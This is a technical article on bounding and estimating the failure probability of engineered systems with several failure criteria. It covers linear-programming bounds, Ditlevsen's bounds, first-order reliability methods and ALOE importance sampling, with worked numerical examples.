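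Both limits are attainable, as these two tables of runs show next to the actual one:

| Criteria violated, and no others | Lowest total | Actual | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 150 | 180 |
| B | 20 | 100 | 130 |
| C | 0 | 80 | 110 |
| D | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| A, B | 180 | 120 | 90 |
| A, C | 110 | 50 | 20 |
| A, D | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| B, D | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| C, D | 50 | 30 | 30 |
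| A, B, C | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 580 | 680 | 710 |

All three columns have the same four single probabilities and the same six pair probabilities, so an analyst who knows only those ten numbers cannot tell the columns apart. The range of 580 to 710, which Ditlevsen's bounds reached with the best order for each side, is therefore the narrowest possible with this information.

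### Why the result is sharp

The argument works for any number of events. Every solution of the program is a complete set of cell probabilities, so it describes a possible system consistent with everything the analyst knows. A narrower interval would exclude one of these systems without grounds. *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (2021) adds that every value between the two bounds is attainable. For example, averaging the first and last columns of the table gives a system that fails in 645 runs per million and still has the right single and pair probabilities.

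Unlike in Ditlevsen's formulas, the order of the events plays no role, because the program imposes all the equations at once.

The pair formulas do not always work as well as they do for the four criteria. Boros notes in *Polynomially computable sharp probability bounds* that Hunter's upper bound with the best tree exceeds the program's upper bound in infinitely many cases. In a simple example, four events form a ring. Each has probability 100 per million, neighbors occur together with probability 50 per million, and opposite events never occur together. Hunter's tree can subtract only three of the four overlaps, which gives 400 − 150 = 250 per million. Any three of the events include an opposite pair, so no three can occur together. Subtracting all four overlaps therefore gives the exact probability, 200 per million, which the program returns for both bounds.

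### Mixed systems and incomplete information

For a mixed system, only the objective of the linear program changes. For the system with the cut sets {A} and {B, C}, the program gives the same range as before, 400 to 510, even with the pair probabilities that involve D.

If a pair probability is missing, the analyst leaves out its equation. Without the overlap of A and B, the range for the probability of any violation widens from 580–710 to 560–800 per million. An engineer who can't give this overlap exactly may still be confident that it is at least 150 per million. Adding that inequality lowers the upper bound to 760 and leaves the lower bound at 560. In the lecture notes *Topics in Structural Reliability*, Song also allows comparisons, such as one component failing no more often than another.

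The program can also expose contradictory inputs. Suppose one expert says that A and B coincide in 300 runs per million and another says that A and C coincide in 250. A occurs in only 400 runs, so at least 150 of them must violate all three criteria. But B and C coincide in only 110 runs, so the program has no solution, whereas Ditlevsen's formulas would still have produced a lower and an upper bound.

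*Multi-scale reliability analysis and updating of complex systems* (2008) extends the method to conditional probabilities, which engineers need when they learn that some part of a system has failed. In the data set, the probability that a failed run violates A is 400 divided by the number of failed runs. The bounds on that number, 580 and 710, put the probability between 0.56 and 0.69. The actual value is 0.59.

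Some knowledge can't be expressed as linear constraints. If the probabilities of A and B are known, independence adds one linear equation, which sets the probability of their overlap to the product of the two. If the analyst knows only ranges for them, that equation multiplies two unknowns, and the program is no longer linear.

### What triples and higher intersections add

With all four triples of the data set (80 for A, B and C, and 20 for each of the others), only ABCD remains free, and

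P(F) = 560 + 140 − ABCD = 700 − ABCD.

ABCD is at most 20, because it can't exceed any triple. It is also at least 20, because the cell for A and D alone contains 20 − 20 − 20 + ABCD runs, which can't be negative. The number of failed runs must therefore be 680, the true value.

Most of this gain comes from the triple A, B and C. Adding only its 80 runs to the singles and pairs narrows the range from 580–710 to 640–680. An analyst with limited time should therefore start with the triple whose members overlap most.

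Other formulas use triples, and Song's lecture attributes them to Hohenbichler and Rackwitz (1983) and Zhang (1993). Like Ditlevsen's formulas, they add the events one at a time, but they place tighter limits on the part of each new event that earlier events cover. For C, the covered part is exactly 130 + 110 − 80 = 160 runs, so C contributes 110. By the same method, D contributes exactly 40, and both formulas give 680.

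In *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union*, Adler, Karp and Ross (2025) start from the error in the inclusion-exclusion formula when it stops after the pairs. If X events occur, X minus the number of pairs among them falls short of 1 by (X − 1)(X − 2)/2. With n events in total, the average shortfall is at least 3/n times the sum of all triple probabilities. For the four criteria this is 105, which raises the lower bound from 560 to 665. A refined version adds, for each pair, the probability of the likeliest triple that the pair forms with a later event. Here it adds 80, 20 and 20 to the original 560, giving a bound of 680.

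Their example has six events with probabilities from 0.19 to 0.24, and the pairs and triples have the probabilities that independence would give. Subtracting all the pair probabilities from the sum of the single-event probabilities gives a lower bound of 0.5975 on the probability that at least one event occurs. The two improved lower bounds are 0.6965 and 0.7032. If the events were fully independent, the exact probability would be 0.766.

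The comparison makes triples look somewhat more useful for the lower bound than they are, because the pairwise bound of 0.5975 can be improved without them. Dawson and Sankoff's formula gives 0.629 from the same totals. Triples improve the upper bound more. Hunter's best tree gives 1.038, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas adding all the triples after subtracting the pairs gives 0.7955.

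### An electrical substation

Song's lecture reports bounds for an electrical substation with two incoming lines, 12 pieces of equipment and 25 cut sets. A piece of equipment fails if the shaking at its location exceeds its capacity. All 12 experience the same earthquake, so their failures are positively dependent. The program has 4,096 unknowns. A simulation puts the failure probability at 0.0752. The bounds are:

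| Information about the equipment | Singles only | With pairs | With pairs and triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0–0.202 | 0.0436–0.146 | 0.0616–0.0942 |
| Nothing about the tie breaker | 0–0.202 | 0.0436–0.146 | 0.0615–0.0943 |
| Nothing about one circuit breaker | 0–0.202 | 0.0267–0.147 | 0.0395–0.1360 |
| That circuit breaker fails with probability at most 0.01 | 0–0.120 | 0.0267–0.0995 | 0.0395–0.0701 |

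The single probabilities give a lower bound of practically zero, because no piece of equipment can bring down the substation alone. Pairs reduce the ratio of the upper bound to the lower to about 3.3, and triples reduce it to about 1.5. The rows with missing information also show where to collect data. Leaving out the tie breaker changes almost nothing, while leaving out the circuit breaker makes the interval from triples three times as wide.

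The last row describes a stronger circuit breaker than the one in the simulation. With the distributions in the lecture, the original breaker would fail with a probability of about 0.09. The upper bound of 0.0701 is also below the simulated 0.0752.

Pair probabilities can be enough to give tight bounds for a smaller system. The 2004 study by Song and Der Kiureghian analyzes a substation with five pieces of equipment and four cut sets, each with two or three members. They calculate the single and pair probabilities from a model of how the connected equipment vibrates, and the upper and lower bounds are almost equal at every level of shaking.

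### The cost of exact answers

The number of unknowns doubles with every added event, so twenty events require 1,048,576 unknowns and thirty require more than a billion. The number of equations grows much more slowly. Twenty events give 211 equations, counting the singles, the pairs and the total.

This difference can be used to save memory. A linear program that has a solution always has an optimal one with no more nonzero unknowns than equations, so for twenty events at most 211 of the million cells need to be nonzero. *Bounds on Reliability of Larger Systems by Linear Programming* (2020) uses delayed column generation, which starts with a few cells and repeatedly searches for another that would improve the result. Each search is an optimization problem with yes-or-no variables, so the method saves memory but takes more computing time. The bottleneck then becomes the number of equations,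 which reaches 1,351 for twenty events when triples are included. Using only a subset of the equations keeps the bounds valid but can widen them, and the paper suggests how to select the subset.

No technique is likely to remove the difficulty altogether. Boros points out that the search for the next cell is NP-hard even with only singles and pairs, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the number of events. Even checking whether given probabilities are consistent is NP-hard in general. A recent preprint, *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (2026), makes the same claim about the bounds themselves.

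### Smaller programs and what they give up

One remedy, the multi-scale approach, is to treat groups of components as single super-components. The analyst uses linear programs to bound each super-component's failure probability and its joint probabilities with other groups, then enters these bounds as inequalities in a program for the whole system. Song describes a network of four substations with 59 components, for which a single program would need 5.76 × 10¹⁷ unknowns. Dividing the network produced 35 programs, the largest with 32,768 unknowns.

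Dividing the system makes the bounds somewhat less sharp, because each group's bounds may come from a different worst case and these worst cases may not be compatible. It also requires a system that divides naturally into parts. Chang and Mori (2014) object in *A Study of System Reliability Analysis Using Linear Programming* that suitable subsystems can be difficult or impossible to find in a general system.

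Chang and Mori's alternative is a relaxed program, which is smaller because it drops some of the conditions on the cells. Every real system still satisfies the remaining conditions, so the bounds stay valid, but they are no longer guaranteed to be the narrowest. For pure series and pure parallel systems, Chang and Mori report results comparable to those of the full program. They split a mixed system into subsystems according to its failure modes and require joint probabilities for only a few components at a time.

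Yang, Alajaji and Takahara (2014), in *Lower Bounds on the Probability of a Finite Union of Events*, show how such a reduction can work. Their unknowns are the probabilities that event i occurs together with exactly k − 1 others. An outcome in which k events occur is counted once for each of them, so dividing the unknowns by k and adding them up gives the probability of the union. For N events this takes N² − N + 1 unknowns, or 381 for twenty events. The program uses each event's own probability and the sum of its overlaps with all the others, but not the individual overlaps. They prove that no better lower bound follows from this information. For the four criteria the lower bound is 580, the same as with all the individual pairs.

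A still smaller program uses only the probabilities that exactly 0, 1, 2, … events occur, and the sums of all single, all pair and all triple probabilities. Boros credits it to András Prékopa in 1988. It no longer distinguishes which criteria overlap, and the cost is clear in the data set:

| Unknowns in the program | Number for 4 events | Number for 20 events | Bounds from singles and pairs | Bounds with triples added |
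|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell | 16 | 1,048,576 | 580–710 | 680 |
| Each event, by number of events occurring | 13 | 381 | at least 580 | – |
| Number of events occurring | 5 | 21 | 560–825 | 665–700 |

The upper bound worsens most, rising from 710 to 825. Hunter's tree gives 710 with very little calculation, so a practical choice for a large series system is to combine his upper bound with the lower bound of Yang and colleagues.

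If only the single probabilities are known, bounds for some mixed systems can be found without a linear program. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, derives formulas for the probability that at least k of n events occur. He starts with any arrangement of the events that has the right single probabilities. He then moves occurrences out of outcomes with fewer than k events and splits up outcomes with more than k, without lowering the probability that at least k occur. The final arrangement attains the upper bound, so the proof also produces the worst case. Salako also shows that the general form of his method is equivalent to Hailperin's program.

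For the four criteria, at most 1,090/2 = 545 runs per million can violate two or more. For three or more, dividing by 3 gives 363, but the sharpest bound is lower. A run that violates at least three criteria must violate at least two of B, C and D. These have 690 violations in total (A has the other 400), so the bound is 690/2 = 345. The actual numbers are 310 runs with two or more violations and 80 with three or more. Both lower bounds are zero, because the single probabilities are small enough that the violations could all occur in different runs.

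## First-order approximation with several limit states

In the invented data set, the single and pair probabilities came from counting runs. A structural engineer usually has limit-state functions instead and calculates the probabilities with the first-order reliability method (FORM). FORM treats every limit-state surface as flat, so the probabilities depend only on each surface's distance from the origin of standard normal space and the angles between the surfaces.

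### Distances and angles

Papaioannou and Straub describe the method in four steps:

1. Convert the inputs to standard normal space and rewrite each limit-state function as Gᵢ(u).
2. Find the design point uᵢ* of each limit state.
3. Replace the limit state with its tangent plane at that point. Let αᵢ be the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the plane and points into the failure event. The reliability index is βᵢ = αᵢ·uᵢ*, and the failure event becomes αᵢ·u ≥ βᵢ.
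4. Calculate the correlation of each pair of linearized safety margins as ρᵢⱼ = αᵢ·αⱼ.

The last step works because Yᵢ = αᵢ·U is a weighted sum of independent standard normal variables. The squared weights add up to 1, so Yᵢ is also standard normal. The correlation of Yᵢ and Yⱼ is the dot product αᵢ·αⱼ, which equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if the planes face the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they face in opposite directions.

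The two elements under a shared load are an example, where u₁ and u₂ are the strengths and u₃ is the load. The first element fails when its strength is low and the load is high, so its normal is (−1, 0, 1)/√2, and the second element's normal is (0, −1, 1)/√2. Only the load appears in both, so the dot product is 0.5. In the design with less variable strengths and a more variable load, the weights on strength and load change to 0.45 and 1.34, and the dot product rises to 1.34²/2, or about 0.9.

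Each limit state's normal has a zero for every input that the limit state doesn't use, so an analyst can search for each design point with only the relevant inputs. According to *New Perspective on Application of First-Order Reliability Method for Estimating System Reliability*, this also works if inputs of different limit states are correlated. The analyst then has to map each design point into the space of all the inputs before calculating the dot products.

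Sørensen's lecture notes *SORM and simulation techniques* (2004) contain an example with two inputs and four limit states, any of which makes the system fail:

| Limit-state function | Reliability index |
|---|---|
| g₁ = exp(u₁) − u₂ + 3 | 3.51 |
| g₂ = u₁ − u₂ + 5 | 3.54 |
| g₃ = exp(u₁ + 4) − u₂ | 3.86 |
| g₄ = 0.1u₁² − u₂ + 4 | 4.00 |

For g₂, the point nearest the origin is (−2.5, 2.5), so the normal is (−0.707, 0.707). For g₄, the nearest point is (0, 4) and the normal is (0, 1). The two planes meet at an angle of 45 degrees, so their margins have a correlation of 0.707. The other correlations range from about 0.5 to 0.96.

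### The failure probability of the system

Once every limit state is flat, the failure probability of a series or parallel system is a value of the multivariate normal distribution. Write Φₘ(b; R) for the probability that m standard normal variables with correlation matrix R all lie below the limits b₁, …, bₘ. A series system survives if every Yᵢ is below its βᵢ, and therefore

P(F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₘ) ≈ 1 − Φₘ(β; R).

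A parallel system fails if every Yᵢ is at least βᵢ, or equivalently if every −Yᵢ is at most −βᵢ. Changing the sign of all the variables leaves their joint distribution the same, which gives

P(F₁ ∩ … ∩ Fₘ) ≈ Φₘ(−β; R).

Both formulas are exact if the limit states really are planes. For example, take two planes at distance 3, each with a failure probability of 1,350 per million:

| Correlation | Both fail, per million | At least one fails, per million |
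|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2,698 |
| 0.5 | 82 | 2,618 |
| 0.9 | 610 | 2,089 |
| 1 | 1,350 | 1,350 |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 lowers the failure probability of the series system by 3 percent but makes joint failure 45 times as likely.

### Where to linearize a parallel system

A series system can fail near any of the individual design points, so it makes sense to place the tangent planes there. A parallel system fails only where all the criteria are violated, which may be far from an individual design point. Its tangent planes are better placed at the joint design point, the point nearest the origin where every Gᵢ(u) is zero or negative. This point often lies in a corner where several limit states meet.

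In Sørensen's example of a parallel system, the same kinds of curves lie closer to the origin:

- g₁ = exp(u₁) − u₂ + 1
- g₂ = u₁ − u₂ + 1
- g₃ = exp(u₁ + 2) − u₂
- g₄ = 0.1u₁² − u₂ + 2

The joint design point is (−1.23, 2.16), where the curves for g₃ and g₄ cross. The other two criteria are already violated there, so Sørensen leaves them out. The tangents to the two remaining curves at this point are 2.02 and 1.81 from the origin, and their margins have a correlation of about 0.2. These values give a system index of 2.92, or a failure probability of 0.00175. Integrating directly over the curved region gives 0.0017.

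Sørensen also mentions an older, cruder version that keeps the tangents at the individual design points. Here it gives a probability of about 0.0042, 2.5 times too high. The design point of g₄ alone is (0, 2), where the third criterion is still met by a wide margin, so the slope of the curve there is a poor guide to the corner where the system fails.

In his class notes, Song warns that curvature can cause huge errors in the older version, but also that a joint design point may be hard to find or may not exist. The search for one must satisfy several conditions at once and can stop at a corner that is not the nearest. It is also useless if the origin violates all the criteria, because the origin is then the nearest failing point. In that case, Sørensen describes the safe inputs as a union and treats the problem as a series system.

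### Several design points and mixed systems

A single limit state can also curve around the origin and come close to it in more than one place. One tangent plane then misses part of the failure event. The analyst can place a tangent plane at each of these points and treat the planes as a series system. Ditlevsen and Madsen call this multi-point FORM.

Sørensen gives an example with two such points, at distances of 2.784 and 3.501. The nearer plane alone gives a failure probability of 0.00268. The planes face partly away from each other, with a correlation of −0.337, so their failure regions hardly overlap and the second adds almost its full probability. Together they give 0.00291, which corresponds to a reliability index of 2.758, compared with 2.755 from numerical integration. The improvement depends on finding the second point, which a search that stops at the first minimum would miss.

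Mixed systems have no comparable formula. Papaioannou and Straub apply inclusion-exclusion to the cut sets, which reduces the problem to adding and subtracting the failure probabilities of parallel systems. For the cut sets {A} and {B, C}, the system failure probability is P(A) + P(B and C) − P(A and B and C). An accurate result requires a separate joint design point for each intersection, so the tangent plane for B may differ between terms.

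The number of terms also grows quickly. Sørensen describes a truss with ten bars that collapses if any two of six bars fail or if any one of the other four does. This gives 19 cut sets and 524,287 terms. *Equivalent Components in First-Order System Reliability* (Gollwitzer and Rackwitz, 1983) covers a shortcut that replaces each cut set with an equivalent component. In Sørensen's version, this component is a single plane with the same reliability index as the cut set. Its direction is chosen so that a small shift of the joint design point changes both indices by the same amount. The truss then becomes a series system of 19 planes, whose correlations are again dot products.

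This is a further approximation, since a corner and a plane with the same probability can overlap differently with a third event. Sørensen has a more basic reservation about such models of redundant structures, which is that the load on the remaining bars depends on the order in which the others fail and on how much load they still carry afterwards. He therefore advises against making the reliability model more detailed than the structural model justifies.

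### Evaluating the normal integral

If all the correlations have the same positive value ρ, a formula from Dunnett and Sobel (1955) reduces the normal integral to one dimension. Each variable can be written as

Yᵢ = √ρ S + √(1 − ρ) Eᵢ,

where S is a standard normal variable shared by all the events and the Eᵢ are independent of S and of each other. If S has the value t, the failure events are independent, and event i does not occur with probability Φ((βᵢ − √ρ t)/√(1 − ρ)). Multiplying these probabilities and averaging over t gives

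P(F) = 1 − ∫ φ(t) ∏ᵢ Φ((βᵢ − √ρ t)/√(1 − ρ)) dt,

where φ is the standard normal density. Ten planes at distance 3 with correlations of 0.9, for example, have a union with a probability of about 4,700 per million. Adding their single probabilities would give 13,500.

Correlations in real systems are rarely all equal, so engineers have looked for a single value to replace them. *Papers, Volume 1 1962-1985* (Thoft-Christensen, 2006) reprints a 1982 study by Thoft-Christensen and Sørensen that uses the average correlation. They tested it on almost 20,000 randomly generated correlation matrices for three, five or ten failure events, and the estimated failure probability never fell below Ditlevsen's lower bound. They suspected that the estimate is never lower than the true failure probability of a series system, but could confirm this only for three events. The test is weak evidence for larger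 systems, because an estimate above the lower bound can still be below the true probability. In Sørensen's series example, the average correlation is 0.786 and gives 428 failures per million, compared with about 360 for the actual correlations.

*Taylor Expansion of Series System Reliability* (1984) starts from equal correlations and corrects for departures from them with a second-order Taylor expansion. According to the abstract, its rule of thumb, which omits the usual factor of ½ from the second-order term, is surprisingly accurate.

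Song keeps the shared variable but lets each event depend on it to a different degree. The correlations then have the form ρᵢⱼ = rᵢrⱼ, and the integral remains one-dimensional. The analyst chooses the r values whose products come closest to the given correlation matrix. In one of Song's applications, to the components of a bridge, the average error in the correlations was about 3 percent. Adding more shared variables improves the fit but also adds dimensions to the integral.

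A method that Alan Genz published in 1992 handles any correlation matrix. It calculates the probability one event at a time and averages over many sampled points. For example, the joint failure of two planes at distance 3 with a correlation of 0.5 can be written using Y₁ = Z₁ and Y₂ = 0.5Z₁ + 0.866Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent. The first failure requires Z₁ ≥ 3, which has a probability of 0.00135. The method then samples a value of Z₁ from this tail. At the tail's median, 3.205, the second failure requires Z₂ ≥ 1.61, which has a probability of 0.053, and the product is 72 per million. A more extreme value, which only a tenth of the tail exceeds, gives 117 per million. The average over the whole tail is the exact answer, 82 per million. Plain simulation would need about 12,000 samples to see one joint failure on average, but every point sampled with Genz's method contributes to the estimate.

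### Geometric bounds on a pair probability

Ditlevsen's bounds avoid the large integral because they need only pairs. Haukaas gives the pair probability as

pᵢⱼ = Φ(−βᵢ)Φ(−βⱼ) + ∫ φ₂(βᵢ, βⱼ; r) dr, with r running from 0 to ρᵢⱼ,

where φ₂ is the density of two standard normal variables with correlation r. The product is the value for independent events, and the integral adds the effect of raising the correlation from 0 to ρᵢⱼ. For two planes at distance 3 with a correlation of 0.5, the product contributes only 1.8 of the 82 joint failures per million.

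In 1979 Ditlevsen also gave bounds on the pair probability that require no integration. Draw the two limit states as lines that cross at a point A. The two events occur together in the wedge beyond both lines. Now draw a line through A perpendicular to limit state i. It forms a right-angled corner with that limit state, and the probability of this corner is a simple product because perpendicular directions are independent:

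qᵢ = Φ(−βᵢ) Φ(−(βⱼ − ρβᵢ)/√(1 − ρ²)).

Swapping i and j gives the corner on the other limit state, qⱼ. If the correlation is positive, the wedge is wider than a right angle. Both corners fit inside it and together they cover it, so

max(qᵢ, qⱼ) ≤ pᵢⱼ ≤ qᵢ + qⱼ.

If the correlation is negative, the wedge is narrower than a right angle and fits inside each corner, so pᵢⱼ lies between 0 and the smaller of qᵢ and qⱼ.

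For two planes at distance 3, the two corners are equally probable, and the upper bound is twice the lower one. All values are per million:

| Correlation | Bounds on the pair | Exact pair | Bounds on the union | Exact union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56–112 | 82 | 2,587–2,644 | 2,618 |
| 0.9 | 332–663 | 610 | 2,037–2,368 | 2,089 |

The joint probability of the pair is uncertain by a factor of two in both rows. At a correlation of 0.5, this hardly affects the probability of the union, because the joint probability is small compared with the sum of 2,700. At 0.9, the width of the interval for the union is 16 percent of the exact value.

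Ditlevsen's lower bound on the probability of the union subtracts overlaps, so it needs the upper bounds on the pair probabilities, and his upper bound needs the lower ones. In Sørensen's series example, these bounds place the system reliability index between 3.36 and 3.39. Exact pair probabilities narrow the range to 3.381–3.383, while the failure probabilities of the individual limit states alone give 3.28–3.51.

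Sørensen warns that the result is no longer guaranteed if the midpoint of each pair's bounds is used instead. In his numbers, the midpoints give a range of 3.36 to 3.37, which does not overlap the range from exact pair probabilities. At high correlations, the true pair probability can be much closer to the upper bound than to the midpoint, as the table shows for a correlation of 0.9.

Zhao and colleagues find a similar problem with Feng's popular 1989 formula, which multiplies qᵢ + qⱼ by 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two normals. For planes at distances of 2.5 and 3.5 with a correlation of 0.86, it gives 183 per million, which is below both Ditlevsen's lower bound of 196 and the exact value of 212. Zhao and colleagues' own formula, which divides the wedge into smaller pieces, gives 214. In a series system of four planes that includes this pair, the geometric bounds put the failure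 probability between 0.0094 and 0.0115. Using their pair estimates narrows this to between 0.0098 and 0.0102, and numerical integration gives 0.0099. The narrower range is not guaranteed to contain the true failure probability, because it relies on estimated pair probabilities.

### Conditioning on a shared variable

Exact pair probabilities don't prevent Ditlevsen's bounds from widening as the correlation rises. For ten planes at distance 3, they give the following results per million:

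| Correlation | Ditlevsen bounds | Exact union |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,810–12,760 | 10,990 |
| 0.9 | 2,220–8,010 | 4,700 |

At a correlation of 0.9, a plane's overlaps with the earlier planes largely coincide. The lower bound subtracts them all, so only three of the ten planes contribute. Most bars of the steel truss dropped out in the same way. The upper bound subtracts only one overlap per plane and leaves out any additional region the others cover. Thoft-Christensen likewise reports rather wide bounds for correlations above 0.7, especially in systems with many elements.

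Ditlevsen (1982), in *System Reliability Bounding by Conditioning*, states that the bounds are very narrow for correlations up to about 0.5 if the system is highly reliable. For higher correlations, he proposes fixing the value of a variable that many of the failure events share, calculating the bounds for that value, and averaging them over all possible values. Each pair of bounds is valid for its value of the variable, so the averages are valid for the system.

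For the ten planes with a correlation of 0.9, conditioning on the shared variable S in Dunnett and Sobel's formula and then averaging over it narrows the range from 2,220–8,010 per million to about 4,000–5,300. At S = 2, each plane is crossed with a probability of only 0.00024, and both bounds on the union are about 0.0024. At S = 2.5, the bounds are 0.210 and 0.230. They become wide only at larger values of S, reaching 0.66 and 1 at S = 3, but these values are rare enough to carry little weight in the average.

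In this example the events are independent once S is known, so an analyst could calculate the exact answer. Conditioning is more useful when some dependence remains. If each margin has correlation r with the shared variable, fixing that variable lowers the correlation between two margins from ρ to (ρ − r²)/(1 − r²). For ρ = 0.9 and r² = 0.8, the correlation drops to 0.5, where Ditlevsen's bounds work well.

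### Bounds that miss the true probability

Narrow bounds can still miss the actual failure probability, because their width doesn't measure how well the planes match the limit states. In Sørensen's series example, Ditlevsen's bounds with exact pair probabilities are about 359 and 361 failures per million, but integrating over the four curved failure events gives 313. Part of the difference comes from the third limit state. Since exp(x) is never less than 1 + x, g₃ is never less than g₂, so any inputs that violate the third criterion also violate the second, and the third adds no failures. But the tangent planes for these two limit states cross, so the third appears to add some.

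Here the first-order estimates are too high, as they were for the frame with six mechanisms analyzed by Zhao and colleagues. They can also be too low, which is more dangerous. Suppose a system with two independent standard normal inputs fails when the point (u₁, u₂) lies outside a circle of radius 3 centered at the origin, so that g = 9 − u₁² − u₂². The exact failure probability is exp(−4.5) = 0.0111. Every point on the circle is a design point, and a search will return one of them. Replacing the circle with its tangent at that point gives Φ(−3) = 0.00135, about an eighth of the true value.

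An analyst who suspects several design points might place four planes around the circle, at the top, bottom, left and right. The union bound is then 4 × 0.00135 = 0.0054. The pair probabilities are easy to calculate because neighboring planes are perpendicular and the failure regions beyond opposite planes never overlap. Ditlevsen's bounds are 0.005392 and 0.005394. The upper bound is less than half the true probability.

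The four planes form a square around the circle. Inputs between the circle and the square cause failure but lie outside the failure region of every plane. Adding planes shrinks this gap but never closes it. With eight evenly spaced planes, the union bound is 0.0108, still below the true value.

With more inputs, the error can become much larger. If ten standard normal inputs must stay within a sphere of radius 3, the reliability index is still 3. Approximating the sphere with two planes for each input, one on either side of the origin, gives a union bound of 0.027, but the true failure probability is 0.53.

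Simulation would quickly reveal the problem in these cases. Ten thousand random samples of the two inputs would produce about 111 failures, whereas the four planes predict 54.

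## Sampling the union of failure events

When the bounds are too far apart, an analyst can estimate the failure probability by random sampling. In plain simulation, almost every run uses inputs that meet all the criteria. A more efficient method draws only inputs that violate at least one criterion and uses the union bound to correct for this selection. Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2018), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, call the method ALOE, for "at least one rare event". They trace it to Karp and Luby's 1983 work on counting problems in computer science.

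### From the union bound to an estimate

Let μ be the probability that at least one failure event occurs, and let μ̄ be the sum p₁ + … + pₘ. One draw has four steps:

1. Choose event i with probability pᵢ/μ̄.
2. Draw an input from its usual distribution, restricted to Fᵢ.
3. Count how many failure events occur at this input. Call the number S. It is at least 1, because Fᵢ occurs.
4. Record the value μ̄/S.

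The estimate is the average of the recorded values over n draws.

The estimate is unbiased however the failure events depend on each other. Suppose an outcome x has probability p(x) and belongs to S(x) failure events. The chance of picking event i and then drawing x is (pᵢ/μ̄) × (p(x)/pᵢ) = p(x)/μ̄, which is the same for every event that contains x, so the total chance of drawing x is S(x)p(x)/μ̄. Multiplying this by the recorded value μ̄/S(x) gives p(x), and summing p(x) over all failing outcomes gives μ. For continuous inputs, densities replace the probabilities p(x).

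The same argument gives the variance. The average of the squared recorded value is μ̄ times the sum of p(x)/S(x), which is at most μ̄μ because S(x) is at least 1. Subtracting μ² and dividing by the number of draws gives

variance ≤ μ(μ̄ − μ)/n.

If the events never overlap, μ equals μ̄ and the variance is zero. Every draw then records μ̄, which is the right answer.

This limit depends on the unknown μ, but Owen and colleagues also prove that the relative standard error is at most √((m + 1/m − 2)/(4n)), which an analyst can calculate in advance from the number of events alone. The worst case occurs when half of the failure probability comes from outcomes that violate exactly one criterion and half from outcomes that violate all m.

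### A thousand draws from the four criteria

In the invented data set, μ̄ is 1,090 per million. The method chooses A in 37 percent of draws, B in 30, C in 25 and D in 8, and then picks at random one of the runs that violate the chosen criterion. Runs with several violations come up more often than their share of the failures, but each records a smaller value:

| Criteria the drawn run violates | Share of draws | Recorded value, per million |
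|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% | 1,090 |
| 2 | 42.2% | 545 |
| 3 | 16.5% | 363.3 |
| 4 | 7.3% | 272.5 |

The average recorded value is 680 per million, which equals the true probability. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is 9.7 per million, or 1.4 percent of the true value. The variance limit guarantees at most 2.5 percent, and the formula that uses only the number of events guarantees at most 2.4 percent. Plain sampling with 1,000 runs has a relative standard error of about 121 percent and would find no failures about half the time. It would need about 7.3 million runs to match ALOE's standard error.

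A 95 percent confidence interval from the 1,000 draws would be about 38 per million wide. The pair probabilities give a wider range, 580 to 710 per million, but it is certain to contain the true value, whereas about one confidence interval in twenty misses it.

The draws can also be used to estimate the probability of other combinations of the same events. Each draw then records μ̄/S if the system fails and zero if it doesn't. For the mixed system with the cut sets {A} and {B, C}, 1,000 draws estimate the failure probability, 430 per million, with a standard error of 2.5 percent. The pair probabilities only bounded it between 400 and 510 per million. For the parallel system, the standard error is 11 percent because few draws violate every criterion. Drawing only from the 90 runs that violate D, the rarest event, reduces the standard error to 6 percent.

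### Drawing from beyond a plane

The data set makes sampling look easier than it is, since anyone who can list the failing runs can also count them. In a real problem the method needs the exact single probabilities and a way to draw from each failure event. Flat limit states in standard normal space provide both. The single probability is Φ(−βᵢ), and a draw from beyond the plane takes two random ingredients, a standard normal vector z and a number v that is uniform between 0 and 1:

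y = −Φ⁻¹(v Φ(−βᵢ)), u = z + αᵢ(y − αᵢ·z).

The first formula samples a distance y beyond βᵢ with the right probability. The second moves z along the normal αᵢ to that distance without changing its components perpendicular to αᵢ. Counting the events that occur at u takes one dot product per plane.

For the ten planes at distance 3 with a correlation of 0.9, Ditlevsen's bounds on the failure probability were 2,220 and 8,010 per million. The variance limit guarantees that an estimate from 1,000 ALOE draws has a standard error of at most 4.3 percent of that probability, or about 200 per million.

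Some problems involve thousands of planes. *Surface decomposition method for sensitivity analysis of first-passage dynamic reliability* (2025) considers structures that fail if any response, such as the sway of a floor, exceeds its threshold at any moment. If the structure responds linearly to normally distributed loads, each response defines a plane at each time step. Twenty responses over 1,000 time steps would give 20,000 failure events.

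### Polygons and power grids

Owen and colleagues first tested ALOE on a problem with a known answer. Two standard normal inputs must stay inside a polygon with 360 sides drawn around a circle of radius τ. The polygon is so close to the circle that the failure probability is almost exactly exp(−τ²/2). They compared ALOE with mvtnorm, a widely used program based on Genz's method for normal integrals, and repeated each calculation 100 times. ALOE used 1,000 draws per calculation and mvtnorm up to 25,000 points. Their mean squared errors correspond to these typical relative errors:

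| τ | Failure probability | ALOE | mvtnorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.135 | 2.0% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.0111 | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3% | 15% |
| 5 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4% | 135% |
| 6 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.3% | 66% |
| 8 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.3% | 37% |

ALOE's error hardly changes as failure becomes rarer. The program is far more accurate when failure is frequent, but it calculates the probability of staying inside the polygon, which must be subtracted from 1 to get the probability of failure. When failure is rare, a tiny error in the calculated probability can exceed the probability of failure itself. Owen and colleagues point out that the program wasn't designed for this purpose. They also suspected that the polygon's symmetry might favor ALOE, so they repeated the test with only the 72 prime-numbered sides, and ALOE's error stayed at about 3 percent.

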